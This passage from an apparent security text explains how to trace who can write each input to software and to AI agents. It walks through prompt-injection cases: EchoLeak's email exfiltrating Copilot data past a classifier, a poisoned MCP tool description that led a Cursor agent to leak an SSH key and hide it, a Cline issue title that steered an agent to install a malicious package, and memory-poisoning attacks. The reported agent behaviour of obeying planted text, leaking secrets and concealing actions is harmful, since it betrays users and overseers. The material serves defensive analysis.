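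A flaw in the Galaxy S8 also shows why W(x) has to include people who can replace a file. A privileged Samsung service records why the phone last restarted in a log file. Any program in a certain group could replace that file with a symbolic link, a pointer to another file, and the service would then write to wherever the link pointed. Lee and colleagues confirmed that they could redirect the service's writes into a protected folder, and Samsung acknowledged the flaw. The triage agent has a similar weakness if a configuration setting gives the name of its instruction file, because someone who can edit the setting but not the instruction file could make the agent read a different file.

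Nobody seems to have built an equivalent of PolyScope for a repository and its agents, where the permissions are spread across GitHub's settings, the agent's own configuration and each supplier's service. The maintainers would have to collect these permissions by hand.

### Permissions that overstate access

A permission in one policy doesn't always let someone write, because another policy may forbid it. On the Pixel 3a with Android 9, PolyScope found 4,296 cases in which the main mandatory rules alone would let a program read a file that an adversary could modify. After it applied the other permissions as well, 85 remained. The two figures use slightly different units, and about a quarter of the cases across the study couldn't be checked against the other policies, but the difference is still very large. For the triage agent, a contractor might have permission to edit the repository while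 a separate rule blocks any change that a maintainer hasn't approved. An analyst who checked only the list of people with access would put the contractor in W(x) for the instruction file.

Even a program that has permission to read a file may never open it, so Lee and colleagues treat PolyScope's output as a list of cases to test. They ran the phones' software with existing testing tools, examined the results by hand, and describe two previously unknown kinds of vulnerability. That is few compared with thousands of possible attacks, but the tools weren't designed to make programs open every file they could, so we can infer little about how many of the remaining cases are harmless.

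### Permissions that change

An influence set describes the permissions at one moment. On the Pixel 3a, violations doubled from 1,059 under Android 10 to 2,127 under Android 11. Google had added a new protection for shared storage, but the older permissions had become weaker at the same time. PolyScope's total includes some cases that the new protection would block, but an analyst who kept using the Android 10 results would still have had an outdated list.

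Attackers can also change permissions themselves. Jaeger (2024) points out that an adversary who hijacks a program can make it change the permissions on anything it owns and create files as traps for other programs. If the triage agent's credentials let it invite collaborators to the repository, a stranger who steered the agent could gain the right to edit the instruction file, even though the original W(x) for that file would have listed only employees.

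Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no method can determine in advance, for every system, whether some series of changes could give a particular party a particular right. They represented permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each party, a column for each object and the party's rights in each cell. Commands can add rows, columns and rights, and they are flexible enough to simulate any computer program. A method that always predicted whether a party could gain a right could therefore also predict whether any given program would ever stop, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

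The influence-set calculation avoids this problem because it works on a fixed set of permissions, so it always finishes. The proof also applies only to the general case. Lee and colleagues note that researchers responded by designing more restricted models in which the question can be answered. In one of these, the take-grant model, a party can obtain an existing right only through "take" and "grant" links between parties and objects. An analyst can examine those links to find out who might eventually hold a right.

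PolyScope takes a cruder approach that would also suit the maintainers. It assumes that users will grant every "dangerous" permission an app requests, rather than predicting which ones they will grant. The maintainers could likewise add to W(x) anyone who can give themselves write access to x, whether or not they have done so. Everyone who can change the list of collaborators would then count as a writer of every file in the repository. If the agent's credentials let it change that list, the list needs its own row in the table, with the agent's context flowing into it.

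## Tracing attacker influence through program code

Taint analysis marks untrusted data as tainted and tracks it through the code to find which inputs a program passes on. For example, it can support a VEX claim that no untrusted text reaches the Log4j logger.

### A six-line program

Here is a simplified part of the script that handled the company's issues before it had a triage agent. The function `run` passes text to the shell, and the program `notify` posts a message in the maintainers' chat.

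```
1  title = issue.title
2  short = shorten(title)
3  line  = "New issue: " + short
4  safe  = quote(line)
5  run("echo " + safe)
6  run("notify " + line)
```

The analysis needs a list of sources (here `issue.title`) and a list of sinks (here `run`). It usually also has a list of sanitisers, functions that make data safe for a particular sink. The sanitiser here is `quote`, which wraps text so that the shell treats all of it as data.

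| Line | What the analysis does | Tainted variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a source and marks the variable that receives it | title |
| 2 | Looks inside `shorten`, sees that it returns part of what it was given, and marks the result | title, short |
| 3 | Marks the result, because part of it is tainted | title, short, line |
| 4 | Recognises a sanitiser and leaves its result unmarked | title, short, line |
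| 5 | Finds a sink that receives only unmarked text, and reports nothing | title, short, line |
| 6 | Finds a sink that receives `line`, and reports a flaw | title, short, line |

A stranger could exploit line 6 by opening an issue with a semicolon in the title, followed by a command.

If `shorten` comes from a library whose code the tool can't read, the tool needs a summary of whether the function's output derives from its input. Without one, it may stop tracing the attacker's influence at line 2. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes such summaries and a separate checker that makes sure they don't omit a flow. On the benchmarks, the generated summaries caused no additional false alarms. The checker's verdict holds only for the version of the program it checked, so users need to repeat the check whenever the code changes.

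Sanitisers also complicate taint tracking, because text made safe for a shell command may still be dangerous in a web page. *TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) criticises static tools for treating validation as a barrier that stops either all taint or none.

### Static and dynamic analysis

The table shows a static analysis, which reads the code without running it. A static tool tries to cover every path through the program, including paths nobody has tested, so it raises false alarms. For example, line 6 might run only if a chat setting is on, and the company might never turn it on. The tool will probably still report the flaw, because the code doesn't show what the company chose.

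Dynamic analysis attaches the marks to real data while the program runs. If tainted text reaches line 6, the path is possible, because the program has just taken it. But if the maintainers tested the script only with the chat setting off, a dynamic tool would report nothing, even if they planned to turn the setting on later.

Static analysis is usually the better place to start when looking for inputs an attacker can influence, because wrongly trusting an input tends to do more harm than wrongly distrusting one. Users must tell both static and dynamic tools which data to treat as untrusted. *Mystra* (2026), for example, presents a dynamic framework for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and a language in which users declare the taint rules.

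### Influence without copying

The script also chooses a label for each issue:

```
if "crash" in title:
    label = "bug"
else:
    label = "other"
```

The stranger decides which label the issue gets, but the program copies no part of the title into `label`. The maintainers wrote both possible values. This is an implicit flow, in which tainted data determines which branch the program takes and the branch determines the value. An analysis that marks only copied data would leave `label` unmarked.

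Many tools ignore implicit flows because the marks would otherwise spread too far. If the script began by checking that the title wasn't empty, everything it did afterwards would depend on the title. The tool would then report nearly every sink, and programmers would soon stop reading its reports.

Ignoring them does little harm in a search for command injection, since neither "bug" nor "other" can run as a command, but it matters more for identifying influence. If the company phones an engineer at night about every new bug, a stranger can trigger a call by writing "crash" in a title.

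Branches can also carry a whole text. A program could go through the title letter by letter, adding an "a" to its output when the letter is "a", a "b" when it is "b", and so on. This rebuilds the title without copying any of its characters, so the stranger's command could reach the shell unmarked.

### Who supplies the list of sources

The tool reported line 6 only because somebody had listed `issue.title` as a source. If the maintainers deleted that entry, the warning would disappear, but strangers could still attack the script. Taint analysis traces where untrusted data goes, but a person has to specify which data is untrusted, and that requires an attacker model.

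Static taint analysis has long worked this way. *Finding Security*, an early proposal for finding flaws in web applications, relied on user-provided specifications, and its appendix lists descriptions of sources and sinks. In *InspectJS*, Dutta (2021) considers taint tracking fairly well established but calls writing the specifications "still more of an art than a science".

CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing code, lets users choose which sources it treats as untrusted. *Add threat-modeling section to C# MaD docs* explains that users can switch named classes of sources, called "threat models", on or off. By default, CodeQL treats only remote sources as untrusted, meaning requests and responses from the network. Users can also turn on local sources, which are files, command-line arguments, environment variables and databases. GitHub introduced the option for Java in *Code scanning is now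 more adaptable to your codebase* (2023) and extended it to C# in April 2024. It also defined a separate class for Android, which includes the phone's external storage.

Suppose the company rewrote its script in Java, and each of the values below ended up in a shell command. Assuming that CodeQL recognises the functions that read them, it would report:

| Value | Remote sources only | Remote and local sources | Can an outsider write it? |
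|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title, fetched from GitHub | Reported | Reported | Yes |
| Explanation from the lookup service | Reported | Reported | No, but an outsider can choose which one comes back |
| Contents of the cache file | Not reported | Reported | Partly, because it contains error codes that strangers chose |
| Label from the rules file | Not reported | Reported | No |
| Chat address from an environment variable | Not reported | Reported | No |

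The default setting produces two findings for this program and the broader setting produces five, but neither matches the last column. The default misses the cache file, and the broader setting adds the rules file and the chat address, neither of which an outsider can write. The maintainers can't fix this by choosing a different class, because the cache and the rules are both files.

The findings would also be the same for the public and private repositories. *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security* (Boltz, Hahner and colleagues, 2024) notes that source code analyses, including CodeQL's, cannot account for context such as where a program is deployed.

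Some CodeQL queries assume a different attacker. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes a query for libraries that treats whatever other programs pass to a library function as tainted and looks for paths from that data to a shell command. The query skips parameters whose names suggest they are meant to contain commands. A library that never uses the network could get a clean result from the ordinary query and a warning from this one. Which result is more useful depends on who will call the library and with what data, which the library's author often can't know.

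CodeQL users can add their own sources one function at a time. Trail of Bits' *Advanced usage* recommends running a query that lists every source and sink CodeQL recognises in a project, then adding any that are missing. Its sample entry covers a function that reads from a network connection, and labels it "remote" and "manual". For Go programs, GitHub specifies nine fields for such an entry, including the function's name, the kind of source and the entry's provenance. No field records who might be at the other end of the connection. The maintainers would have to get that elsewhere, such as from the table they made in their threat modelling session.

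### Inferring the list automatically

Writing these lists by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to infer them. Two early systems did this from the structure of code. Merlin (2009) calculated each function's most probable role, on the assumption that data travelling from a source to a sink normally passes through a sanitiser. Seldon (2019) extended a small set of labelled functions by analysing a large collection of programs.

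Dutta's InspectJS combined machine learning with CodeQL's hand-written models for JavaScript and found many new sinks. Sinks are arguably easier to identify than sources. An analyst can tell whether a function runs commands by looking at what it does, but has to know who uses the program to tell whether the function's input is untrusted.

More recent systems use language models. In *IRIS*, Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) have a model label functions in a project as possible sources or sinks, and feed the labels into ready-made CodeQL queries. On a benchmark of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL alone found 27. *Less Is More* (2026) adds that IRIS also raised fewer false alarms, and credits its success partly to the narrow job it gives the language model. *QLCoder* (2025) notes that this design limits IRIS to the kinds of flaw its templates cover.

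IRIS more than doubled the number of flaws found, but it still missed over half of the total. It used GPT-4, an old model, and a current one might do considerably better.

Precision can be low even when recall improves. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested newly generated queries with two sets of sources and sinks. With CodeQL's own set, the queries produced 311 alerts, of which 55 were real and 256 were false, a precision of about 18%. With the set that IRIS had inferred, the number of false alarms rose to 383. The paper still describes the two techniques as complementary. The choice of sources and sinks can change the results a great deal even when the queries stay the same.

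Other systems give the language model more evidence. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) has it read a project's documentation and change history, on the grounds that real projects often have undocumented places where data enters. In *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, Ghebremichael (2026) combined language models with CodeQL and found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in four popular JavaScript packages. Finding new vulnerabilities is good evidence that an inferred list of sources is useful, but it doesn't show how many sources the list left out.

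Documentation could help a model work out who is supposed to write an input. If the code has the comment "maintainers edit this file", the model might sensibly leave that file off the list, but the comment could be out of date. A checker can compare a summary of `shorten` with its code, because the code determines what `shorten` does. But even a very capable model can't confirm from the triage script's code that only employees write the rules file.

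### Data that passes through storage

Suppose a stranger signs up for a website with a command as her display name. The sign-up page stores the name in a database, which is harmless. A week later, another page reads the name back and puts it into a shell command.

An ordinary taint analysis can miss this flaw, which security researchers call a second-order vulnerability. The analysis follows the name from the sign-up form to the database and stops there, since storing a name isn't dangerous. On the second page, the name comes from the site's own database, so the analysis doesn't mark it as tainted.

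Dahse and Holz (2014), in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, built a static analysis that connects a program's writes to persistent storage with its reads from it. If tainted data can be written to a location, the analysis treats data read from that location as tainted too. They found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications, including the academic conference management system HotCRP.

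This is more selective than CodeQL's database setting, which would treat every record as untrusted, whoever wrote it. On a library's website, Dahse and Holz's approach could treat the readers' display names as untrusted and still trust the catalogue. But the analysis has to include the code that writes the data. If a different program fills the table, or an employee edits it by hand, the website's code contains no write for the analysis to trace. An influence set can include those writers if somebody lists them.

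The problem hasn't gone away. Rizk and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still list "database blindness" among the main limitations of static analysis.

### Outsiders' data in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. A workflow can call "actions", which are reusable programs often written by other people. GitHub gives the workflow data about the event that triggered it.

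Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues (2023), in *ARGUS*, went through GitHub's documentation and listed every field in that bundle that the person triggering the workflow can completely control. This became their list of sources. They then collected nearly 2.8 million workflows from about a million public repositories and counted how many used each field. Some of the results were:

| Field | Workflows that use it |
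|---|---|
| Branch name of a proposed change | 32,568 |
| Message of the latest commit (saved change) | 7,374 |
| Description of a proposed change | 7,154 |
| Title of a proposed change | 6,469 |
| Issue title | 3,579 |
| Text of a comment | 3,371 |
| Issue description | 3,056 |
| Email address of the latest commit's author | 140 |

The issue number isn't a source, because GitHub generates it. The branch name is by far the most used source. The counts include many workflows that handle the field safely.

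ARGUS first summarises each action, recording which of its inputs can reach a command or an output. It then goes through the workflow step by step, adding an action's summary whenever a step calls that action. The sinks are all the places where a workflow or an action can run commands.

One flaw it found was in a workflow that predicted the type of each new issue for a project called Dynamo. The workflow passed the issue's description to an action that replaced double quotation marks with hyphens, then pasted the result into a shell command. This stopped an attacker from closing the quoted text early. But the shell runs any command written inside `$(...)`, even within double quotes, so a stranger could have stolen the workflow's access token by opening an issue. If somebody had listed the replacement as a sanitiser, the tool would not have reported the flaw.

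Another flaw involved a workflow in VMware's govmomi project that called an action without giving it any input. The action used its default value, the title of the proposed change, and put it into a shell script. A maintainer who read only the workflow would not have seen that an outsider's text was being used.

ARGUS raised alerts on 27,465 workflows. Muralee and colleagues checked all 3,643 alerts that they rated high severity, and random samples of 1,000 medium-severity and 1,000 low-severity alerts. They confirmed 5,298 of these 5,643 alerts, a precision of 94%. An attacker could use 4,307 of the confirmed flaws to compromise the repository. The real total is probably much higher, since they did not check most of the medium- and low-severity alerts.

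We know less about what ARGUS missed. The researchers found no flaws in 100 random workflows without alerts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean more than 80,000 vulnerable workflows in the full collection. ARGUS also can't analyse actions packaged as Docker containers, about 30% of the total, and doesn't follow data through files.

A tool with a good list of sources still misses many flaws if it doesn't track where the data goes. Muralee and colleagues added their own sources and sinks to an existing query from GitHub's security team, which looked for suspicious patterns. The query still found only 1,731 of the 5,298 confirmed flaws. GitHub has since added taint tracking for workflows to CodeQL.

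Two of the false alarms are instructive because they concerned an outsider's influence. In the Gloo project, a workflow checked whether a comment contained "/skip-docs" and kept only the result, true or false. Muralee and colleagues rightly counted the alert as false, since a true-or-false value can't contain a command. But a commenter can still decide what the workflow does next, much as a stranger can choose the label in the triage script.

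The other case involved an action that read a web address from a comment. The action first checked that a particular bot had written the comment, and cancelled the run if not. ARGUS ignores such conditions, so it treated the comment as though anybody could have written it. Here the code did contain information about who could write the input, but an analyst would still have to find out whether a stranger could influence what the bot posted.

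Muralee and colleagues also discovered that anyone could propose merging one branch of a repository into another branch of the same repository, although GitHub's documentation incorrectly listed this as limited to people with write access. Workflows triggered this way ran with access to the repository's secrets. When the researchers took this into account, the number of high-severity alerts rose from 3,244 to 3,643. The workflows and the list of fields were the same in both counts, so all 399 additional alerts came from correcting the mistake about what an outsider could do.

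## The inputs of an AI agent and who can write them

Muralee and colleagues could build their list of sources from GitHub's documentation because a workflow receives its data in named fields. An agent's context is one long text, and some parts of it, such as tool descriptions, don't look like input. To list the inputs, an agent's maintainers have to go through everything the surrounding software puts into the context and ask who could have written each part.

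### A catalogue of agent inputs

The table lists the inputs agents commonly receive. "Approval" means any moment when a person accepted the input, for example by installing a tool or reviewing a file. The last column marks which inputs the issue-triage agent reads.

| Input | Who can write it | Does the user see it? | Can it change after approval? | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's prompt | The developer, and anyone whose text the software inserts | Usually not | Yes, and inserted text differs on every run | Yes, the maintainers' request |
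| User's prompt | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes | Yes | Nobody approves it in advance | No, a stranger's issue starts each run |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Sometimes, as a citation | Yes | No |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Rarely | Yes, at any time | No, unless it gets a browsing tool |
| Emails and calendar entries | Anyone who can send mail or invitations to the address | Only on opening them | Emails rarely, calendar entries yes | No |
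| Issues and comments | In a public repository, anyone with an account | Yes, except for hidden text | Yes, their authors can edit them | **Yes** |
| Tool results and error messages | The supplier, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | Rarely in full | Nobody approves them in advance | **Yes**, explanations of error codes |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier | Usually only a summary | Yes, if they come from the supplier's server | **Yes** |
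| Instruction files and skills | Anyone who can edit the repository, or the publisher of a downloaded skill | On opening the file | Yes | **Yes**, the instruction file |
| Saved memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read, and anyone who can edit the store | Rarely | Yes, on any run | **Yes**, the notes |
| Images | Whoever supplies the page, email or issue that contains them | Yes, but perhaps not the text inside them | Yes, if the page only links to them | Only if it opens screenshots |
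| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and everyone who can influence it | Rarely | Nobody approves them in advance | No |

Developers often write the operator's prompt as a template with gaps that the software fills on each run. Whoever writes the text for a gap writes part of the prompt, which is how issue titles got into the prompt of Cline's agent.

To influence an agent through a retrieved document, an attacker has to get the document into the collection and then get the search software to select it. The second step can be easier than the first. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Christian Schneider cites an experiment in which planting five documents among millions gave an attack success rate above 90%. That experiment used a simple kind of search, and Schneider says the more elaborate search systems used in companies weaken the attack but don't eliminate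 it.

A tool's supplier controls its software, but anyone who can write the data it fetches can also write part of its results. Even a mail tool with no malicious code will return an attacker's email. Less obviously, error messages can also contain an attacker's text, because programs often repeat the value that caused the error. If the error-code tool returns "unknown code" followed by whatever the agent sent, a stranger who supplies the code can write part of the result, as well as choose which explanation comes back.

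A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A maintainer who reviews a skill or an instruction file may not see everything in it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub aimed at AI systems, cites backdoors that attackers wrote into instruction files using invisible characters. It also cites research in which attacks through instruction files, templates and tool servers hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts.

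Hidden text is also common in the attacks that researchers study. Of the 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 27 used text that a person would probably not notice. Three of those put the instructions in images, where a model could read them but a person couldn't. The table's column on what the user sees therefore overstates what users notice, because it covers what appears on the screen.

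Schneider suggests trusting a message from another agent no more than the least trustworthy input that agent received. In one of his scenarios, a customer-service system has one agent that reads customers' tickets and another that can change their accounts. A customer hides an instruction in a ticket, the first agent passes it on, and the second carries it out. A supervising agent logs the change as legitimate because both agents followed the agreed protocol. Agents have also exchanged messages through channels that their designers had not recorded, so a list of the official channels may be incomplete.

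### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real target.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the attacker model. The attacker has no access to Copilot or to anything else inside the company, but can send an email to an employee who uses Copilot. The attack then works like this:

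1. The attacker writes an email that appears to ask the employee, not Copilot, to compile confidential project files. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injection, and this wording got past it.
2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the mailbox and files, and puts the email into the context alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the email and writes an answer containing an image. The image's web address includes the confidential data. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but missed a format that lists the address separately from the link.
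4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the data out. A security rule blocked unknown sites, but the attacker could route the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email. Schneider describes invisible text in the email, whereas Reddy and Gujral describe instructions disguised as normal business language. The sender wrote the text in both accounts, so the difference matters little for identifying which inputs an attacker can influence.

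When Copilot composed its answer, its context contained text from at least four parties: Microsoft wrote the system prompt, the employee wrote the question, colleagues wrote the internal documents, and the attacker wrote the email. An inventory would have listed Copilot and the mail service, but not who sends the mail. A data-flow diagram would have shown an arrow from the mailbox to Copilot, but would probably have shown the mailbox as one of the company's own data stores.

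Reviewing the parts separately wouldn't have helped much either. According to Schneider, the mail system authenticated incoming mail, the retrieval step filtered content, and the model and its connectors had access controls. The arrow needed a note saying that outsiders can put text in an employee's mailbox. Everyone at the company knew this, and the mail server's settings recorded it.

After an attack, an investigator could have found the email from a log of what Copilot retrieved for each answer. The answer itself wouldn't have pointed to the email, because a line in the email instructed Copilot not to refer to it "for compliance". An attacker who can influence an answer can also influence which sources it cites, so a reliable record of sources has to come from the retrieval software rather than the model.

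### A poisoned tool description

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server provides tools and a description of each. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test in which the company, which sells security software for agents, gave a malicious tool to the agent in the code editor Cursor.

The tool added two numbers. According to its description, the agent first had to read a settings file and the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and pass both along in an extra field named "sidenote". The description also included an instruction to cover this up with an explanation of how addition works. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box showed only the tool's name and a shortened version of the values, so the key never appeared on the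 screen.

In another test the agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent its emails to that address even when the user had named a different recipient, and it didn't have to call the adding tool for this to happen.

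The supplier of the triage agent's error-code tool could therefore influence replies to issues that contain no error code, because the tool's description is in the context whether or not the agent uses the tool. An analyst who followed only the tool's results would miss this.

The supplier can also change a tool's description after the customer has approved it. Microsoft (2026) gives an example based on attacks that it says have occurred, though it names no victim. A finance team sets up an agent to handle invoices and approves an outside company's tool for checking bank details. Later, a developer updates the tool's server. The name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the full description now includes an instruction to summarize the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to the call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about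 a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary too.

| Record | What it would have contained |
|---|---|
| Inventory of tools | The same tool from the same supplier, before and after |
| Approval record | A decision about text that is no longer in use |
| Copy or hash of the approved description | A mismatch as soon as the description changed |
| Log of tool calls with full values | The invoice summary going out |
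| Log of tool names only | An ordinary call to an approved tool |

Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of the tool's description and checking it before running the tool. If the hash didn't match, the finance team would know to read the description again, but not whether the change was malicious or who at the supplier had made it. Suppliers also change descriptions for good reasons, and a team that gets a mismatch every week may start approving the new descriptions without reading them.

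A hash also detects changes only to the tool's description. The supplier could leave the description unchanged and put the same instruction in the tool's results, which are different on every call.

### From an issue title to a software release

The Cline case shows that a stranger's text can reach an agent through an issue title. In adnanthekhan's tests, the title was written to look like a tool result. It began with "Tool error" and said that the agent would need to install a helper package before it could continue.

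The package's address began with the name of Cline's own repository, but it could lead to a version of the code that a stranger had saved in a personal copy of that repository. The package contained a script that ran automatically during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the script first.

The triage job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains how an attacker could still reach the credentials for publishing Cline. The triage job shared a store of build files with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace files in the store and wait for the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials, to load them. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

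| Content | Apparent author | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | Cline's maintainers | Anyone with a GitHub account, through the issue title |
| The helper package | Cline, going by its address | Anyone with a copy of the repository |
| Stored build files | Cline's build jobs | Anyone who could steer the triage agent |
| The nightly release | Cline's maintainers | Everyone above |

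The workflow's configuration file alone would have revealed the top row. The setting that lets people without write access start the agent was an asterisk, meaning everyone, and the list of permitted tools included a command line. Rizwan concludes that giving a model command-line access while it reads untrusted input amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user.

The link through the build files was much harder to find. GitHub lets any job in a repository use the shared store, even if the job's own file never mentions it. A diagram drawn from the triage workflow would have had no arrow to the store, so the analyst needed to know GitHub's rule.

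After adnanthekhan published the flaw on 9 February, Cline tried to revoke its credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. Npm's management page wrongly showed no active credentials, so Cline believed that no outsider could publish there. Eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says Cline now tests whether a credential still works instead of relying on the management page.

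No one has proven that the thief got in through an issue title. But adnanthekhan found signs in the nightly job's records that somebody had tampered with the stored files, and Rizwan confirms that an attacker could have got in that way.

Other coding agents have had similar flaws. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* lists disclosures in which pull request titles and issue comments led Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents to reveal credentials. It also cites *GitInject* (2026), which reproduced eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows using agents from four AI providers.

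### Poisoned memory

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text affected the agent during the run in which the agent read it. If the agent saves that text to memory, it can affect later runs. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker could plant instructions in a document that the agent would read, but had no direct access to the agent's memory.

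For the attack to work, the agent must save the attacker's text as a memory, a later session must retrieve it, and the agent must then act on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results in which one model saved the planted memory in 99.8% of attempts, and agents did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of the tests where the memory was retrieved.

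In tests where a separate program managed the model's memory, the program retrieved planted preferences for 90–95% of related questions but only 3–8% of unrelated ones. Memories designed to trigger an action were harder to plant than memories that changed how the model behaved.

The high figures for single steps can therefore overstate how often the whole attack would succeed. If an agent saved 90% of planted memories, retrieved 5% of those and acted on 75% of what it retrieved, about 3% of attempts would succeed. If the attacker chose a topic that came up often and retrieval rose to 95%, about 64% would succeed.

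The triage agent is more vulnerable than the agents in these retrieval tests because its software loads every saved note, including any planted ones, on every run. This is how outsiders entered the notes' influence set.

In another attack, MINJA, the attacker has only an ordinary user's access. They ask the agent questions, and the agent saves records of those exchanges and later retrieves them for other users. MINJA's creators reported that they could plant records more than 95% of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that they mostly tested it under idealised conditions.

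Dehghantanha gives "writable memory" as the typical precondition for attacks on an agent's memory. Both experiments show that someone other than the attacker can have the write access, as with the triage agent's notes.

It can also be hard to find every place where an agent writes to its memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports four ways that earlier research had identified:

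- the agent saves something because a request or document says to;
- its system prompt tells it to save certain things;
- the software shortens a long conversation into a summary;
- the agent turns an experience into a procedure that it will follow in future.

Maintainers who searched only for a "save note" command would probably miss the summaries. They might also be reluctant to restrict saving, because aggressive saving and retrieval help agents with long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that these practices also make agents easier to poison.

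### Injected instructions on the open web

These were mostly researchers' attacks. To see what other people were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Software flagged phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

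Some of the remaining passages were pranks meant to change an AI assistant's tone, and others were requests to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of passages were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments.

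The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the count and the increase could both be very small. The search covered only known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so the results are a minimum.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also finds that such text is already on the web, and describes it as a growing source of tension between automated readers and the sites they read. This fits Google's examples of site owners who wanted agents to stay away. These owners may not think of themselves as attackers, but from the agent operator's point of view, they are influencing its input. An attacker model that covered only criminals who break into websites would leave out the people who wrote much of what Google found.

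The low level of sophistication is mildly reassuring for an agent that browses widely. It is weak evidence about the risk to the triage agent, because a stranger who wants to attack one company can write directly to its repository without having to hope that an agent will visit a web page.

### Trusted, partly trusted and untrusted inputs

Wang and colleagues divide an agent's inputs into three classes. The system prompt and the user's prompt are trusted. Tool results are untrusted, because the agent doesn't fully control the environment they come from. Retrieved documents and training data are partially trusted.

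The middle label, "partially trusted", reflects a disagreement between attacker models. According to the survey, most papers treat retrieved documents and training data as trusted, while some consider attackers who can tamper with them. The label doesn't mean that anyone measured these inputs and found them moderately safe. Maintainers can often settle the question for their own system by finding out who can add documents to the collection.

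The division classifies inputs by the route they take into the context, but one route can carry text by different people, so it is only a reasonable first guess. If the maintainers trust their own project's website and let the agent read its help pages, the agent will also receive any comments that readers post under them. The attacker in the Cline case exploited the same mistake with a helper package whose address named a repository that the maintainers trusted.

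The user's prompt has a similar problem. A maintainer might copy a customer's email into the prompt and ask the agent to find the relevant bug. The maintainer is honest and typed the request herself, but the customer wrote most of the prompt. The prompt may not mark where the customer's words begin. If she attached the email as a file instead, the software could label it separately, but that works only if people remember to do it.

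Tool descriptions are hard to place in the division. The agent receives them before it calls any tool, so they aren't tool results. They work like part of the system prompt, but an outside supplier may have written them. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to them as carefully as changes to the system prompt. Memory is also hard to place, because a single notes file can contain one line that a maintainer wrote and another that the agent copied from a stranger.

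A defence can also distrust too much. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a table on a website, using login details from a file. If the software trusts only the user's request, it blocks the booking because the login details came from the file. If it rejects the whole web page because somebody has planted an instruction there, the agent loses the information it needs to make the booking. On a benchmark where outside content often includes instructions that the task requires, one strict defence, CaMeL, completed no tasks.

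Zhang and Lu instead propose trusting the user's request first, then admitting each piece of outside content only if the task needs it. With GPT-4o, an old model, this cut the success rate of attacks on that benchmark from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed more of its tasks.

The method assumes that the user, the agent's provider and outside service providers are all honest, so it doesn't address a malicious tool supplier. It also assumes that planted instructions are irrelevant to the task, which will often be true when the task is to book a table. But the triage agent's task is to deal with whatever strangers report. If a stranger writes that a crash is a duplicate of an issue the maintainers have already fixed, that claim is relevant to the task, but it may be a lie meant to get a report of a real security flaw closed.

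## Tracing attacker influence through a language model

Taint analysis works on ordinary programs because a tool can check whether each line of code passes the data on. A language model has no such lines to check. When the triage agent handles an issue, the model takes in the stranger's text and produces a comment or tool call, but the agent's code doesn't show how much of that output came from the issue.

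### Influence that leaves no copy

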